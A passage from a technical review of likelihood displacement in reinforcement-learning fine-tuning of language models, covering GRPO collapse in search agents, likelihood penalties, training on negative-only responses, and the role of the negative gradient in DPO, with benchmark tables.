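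Filtering with CHES would probably discard the whole prime-number pair, including the information that the second list was incomplete. Token weighting keeps the wrong solution and can still penalize that mistake in full. It can also help when a correct solution's likelihood rises too little, whereas Deng, Ren and colleagues object that filtering addresses only actual declines. They did not test a filter against their method, so it is unknown how much discarding wrong solutions would hurt GRPO training. In his thesis, Ren also argues for judging wrong responses token by token instead of ignoring them.

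### Collapse in search agents

Lazy displacement can do much more damage when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the retrieved passages, and then searches again or answers. Other researchers had already found that GRPO often collapses in this setting. In these experiments, it collapsed within 300 steps for all four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

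The likelihood of correct responses gave an early warning. In a typical run, it went through three phases:

1. It stayed almost flat while rewards rose.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, it fell slowly. Rewards kept rising and the gradients stayed stable, so a developer watching only these would have seen nothing wrong.
3. After about step 120, it fell sharply. The gradients then grew out of control and the reward collapsed.

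The researchers repeated the single-update test at different points in training, using questions from the first 50 in the training set. Between steps 120 and 140, one update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

Likelihood displacement in online reinforcement learning has been described as a "death spiral" because it reinforces itself. A model makes larger prediction errors on tokens it considers unlikely, so penalizing an unlikely wrong response does more to lower the probability of similar correct ones. As responses become less likely, each penalty does more harm, which lowers their probability further.

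Search makes the spiral worse in two ways. First, retrieved passages are unlike the model's own writing, and responses become less likely with each round of search. Second, wrong responses often begin with a good query, which GRPO penalizes along with the wrong answer. The researchers counted a wrong response's first query as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a correct response's query. By step 140, about 60% of first queries in wrong responses were correct. The likelihood of the first query then fell faster than that of the next action, and the model eventually began its responses with random tokens.

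This collapse does not look like squeezing, which would lower entropy by concentrating probability on a few tokens. Entropy rose steeply before the collapse, whereas it had fallen in Lanchantin and colleagues' math runs.

The fix adds a penalty when a query or answer in a correct response becomes less likely than it was before the update, counting only the tokens that lost probability. The penalty also applies to responses with an advantage of zero. In a test with the 3-billion-parameter Instruct model, training collapsed at about step 200 without the penalty and at about step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.2, training was still stable at step 500.

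The table gives the average percentage of exactly matching answers on seven question-answering benchmarks. The GRPO and PPO results come from an earlier paper, and the GRPO results use the best checkpoint before collapse.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with likelihood penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3 | 31.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.5 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
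| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.5 | 39.6 | 48.3 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the penalty alone gave 36.0%. The model tended to search only once before answering, so the researchers weakened the penalty on the final answer to encourage more searches, which raised the score to 44.0%. The abstract reports a relative improvement of 45.2% for this model, but the scores in the table give 41%.

Since preventing the decline also prevented the collapse, displacement was probably a cause of the collapse. But the penalty also limits how far each update can move the model, which might stabilize training for reasons unrelated to displacement. Other researchers have blamed the collapse on differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Deng, Li and colleagues reply that these differences do not explain why PPO is comparatively stable. PPO also lowers the probability of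 bad tokens, but its value function can give different advantages to tokens in the same response, so PPO may not lower the probability of a good first query when the response ends badly.

### Should developers drop the negative gradient?

If penalizing wrong responses causes the problem, the simplest remedy is to train only on correct ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and average accuracy fell from 41.1% with GRPO to 39.8%. Weakening the penalty on every token in wrong solutions gave 40.0%. Without the negative gradient, correct solutions became more likely, but the model did not become more accurate. The 1.3-point loss is small, and about half of it comes from a single AIME problem.

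In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence against dropping the negative gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own responses to 7,500 MATH problems, using only the correct responses in one run and only the wrong ones in another. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

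| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct responses at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on incorrect responses brought the model's single-attempt accuracy almost to GRPO's level, although no update directly raised the probability of a correct response. Lowering the probability of a likely wrong token mostly raises the probabilities of other likely tokens, as in the squeezing analysis. If the model can already solve the problem, those include tokens from correct solutions. The probabilities of tokens the model is nearly certain of hardly change, and training on a problem stops once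 the model no longer gets it wrong.

Training only on correct responses made the model's responses less varied, so it solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each than it had before training. *EAPO* (2026) found a similar pattern outside math, with Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions. Training on good responses alone quickly lowered entropy and shortened the answers, while training on bad ones kept entropy higher and improved rewards faster.

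Negative gradients alone are not enough, however. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of updates on wrong responses alone, and they tested only Qwen models. In *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), training smaller models only on wrong responses mostly worked less well than GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved an average of 69.5% of problems on three competition sets within 256 attempts when trained this way, and 72.5% when trained with GRPO. A weaker model may have fewer good alternatives to gain the lost probability.

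The same paper also suggests that a small gain in likelihood isn't always a fault. It extends token scoring to correct responses, strengthening or weakening the tokens that make correct responses more likely. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, strengthening them raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from GRPO's 42.7% to 46.8% when the model always chose its most likely token. But on the three competition sets, it reduced the share of problems solved in 256 attempts from GRPO's 79.2% to 76.9%, while weakening those tokens raised the share slightly, to 80.0%. When a correct response gains less likelihood, more probability remains for other solutions, which may also be correct.

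GRPO can lose this variety even when it keeps its negative gradient. *SPS* (2026) attributes the loss to squeezing and finds that the share of problems solved within 128 attempts does not rise steadily during training.

### When the negative gradient helps in DPO

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, examined how the role of the negative gradient changes during DPO. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and had the finished models answer new prompts. They then calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the DPO update, raising the probability of preferred responses or lowering that of rejected ones, moved the model toward those answers.

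On prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the upward push moved the model toward its final answers early in training, while the downward push moved it away. Later in training, the downward push moved it toward those answers and the upward push moved it away. On prompts like those in the training data, which the researchers used to probe Pythia, the upward push accounted for most of the movement toward the final answers throughout training.

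Moving toward the final answers is not necessarily an improvement, since those answers may be poor. The researchers therefore removed each push during the phase when it worked against the final answers. Win rates fell whether they removed the downward push early or the upward push late. Each push was useful even when it seemed to work against the final answers, perhaps because it kept the other from going too far.

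They also designed a version of DPO that gives more weight to the upward push on preferred responses early in training and to the downward push on rejected responses later. It beat standard DPO in all their tests. This version weakens the downward push early in training, when removing it entirely had lowered win rates, so the right early weight is probably neither zero nor the standard one. It also weakens the upward push late in training, so the higher win rates are unlikely to come from keeping preferred responses likely.

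For some tasks, a program can confirm failures but not successes. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses such tasks by training only on confirmed failures.

### Is sampling from the current model enough?

The single-update test is strong evidence that online reinforcement learning can still cause likelihood displacement. Sampling from the current model can reduce squeezing, as Ren and Sutherland expected, but it does not make the model's correct and wrong solutions less similar.

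Refreshing the samples may make this worse as the model improves. In the search experiment, wrong responses increasingly began with the same good queries as correct ones because training was working. A filter that removes similar pairs would discard more of the data each round, including many of the responses with only one mistake.

Matching GRPO's performance doesn't show that a method avoids likelihood displacement, because GRPO itself makes some correct responses less likely. Semi-online DPO matched GRPO on most of Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, but it could still have the same problem.
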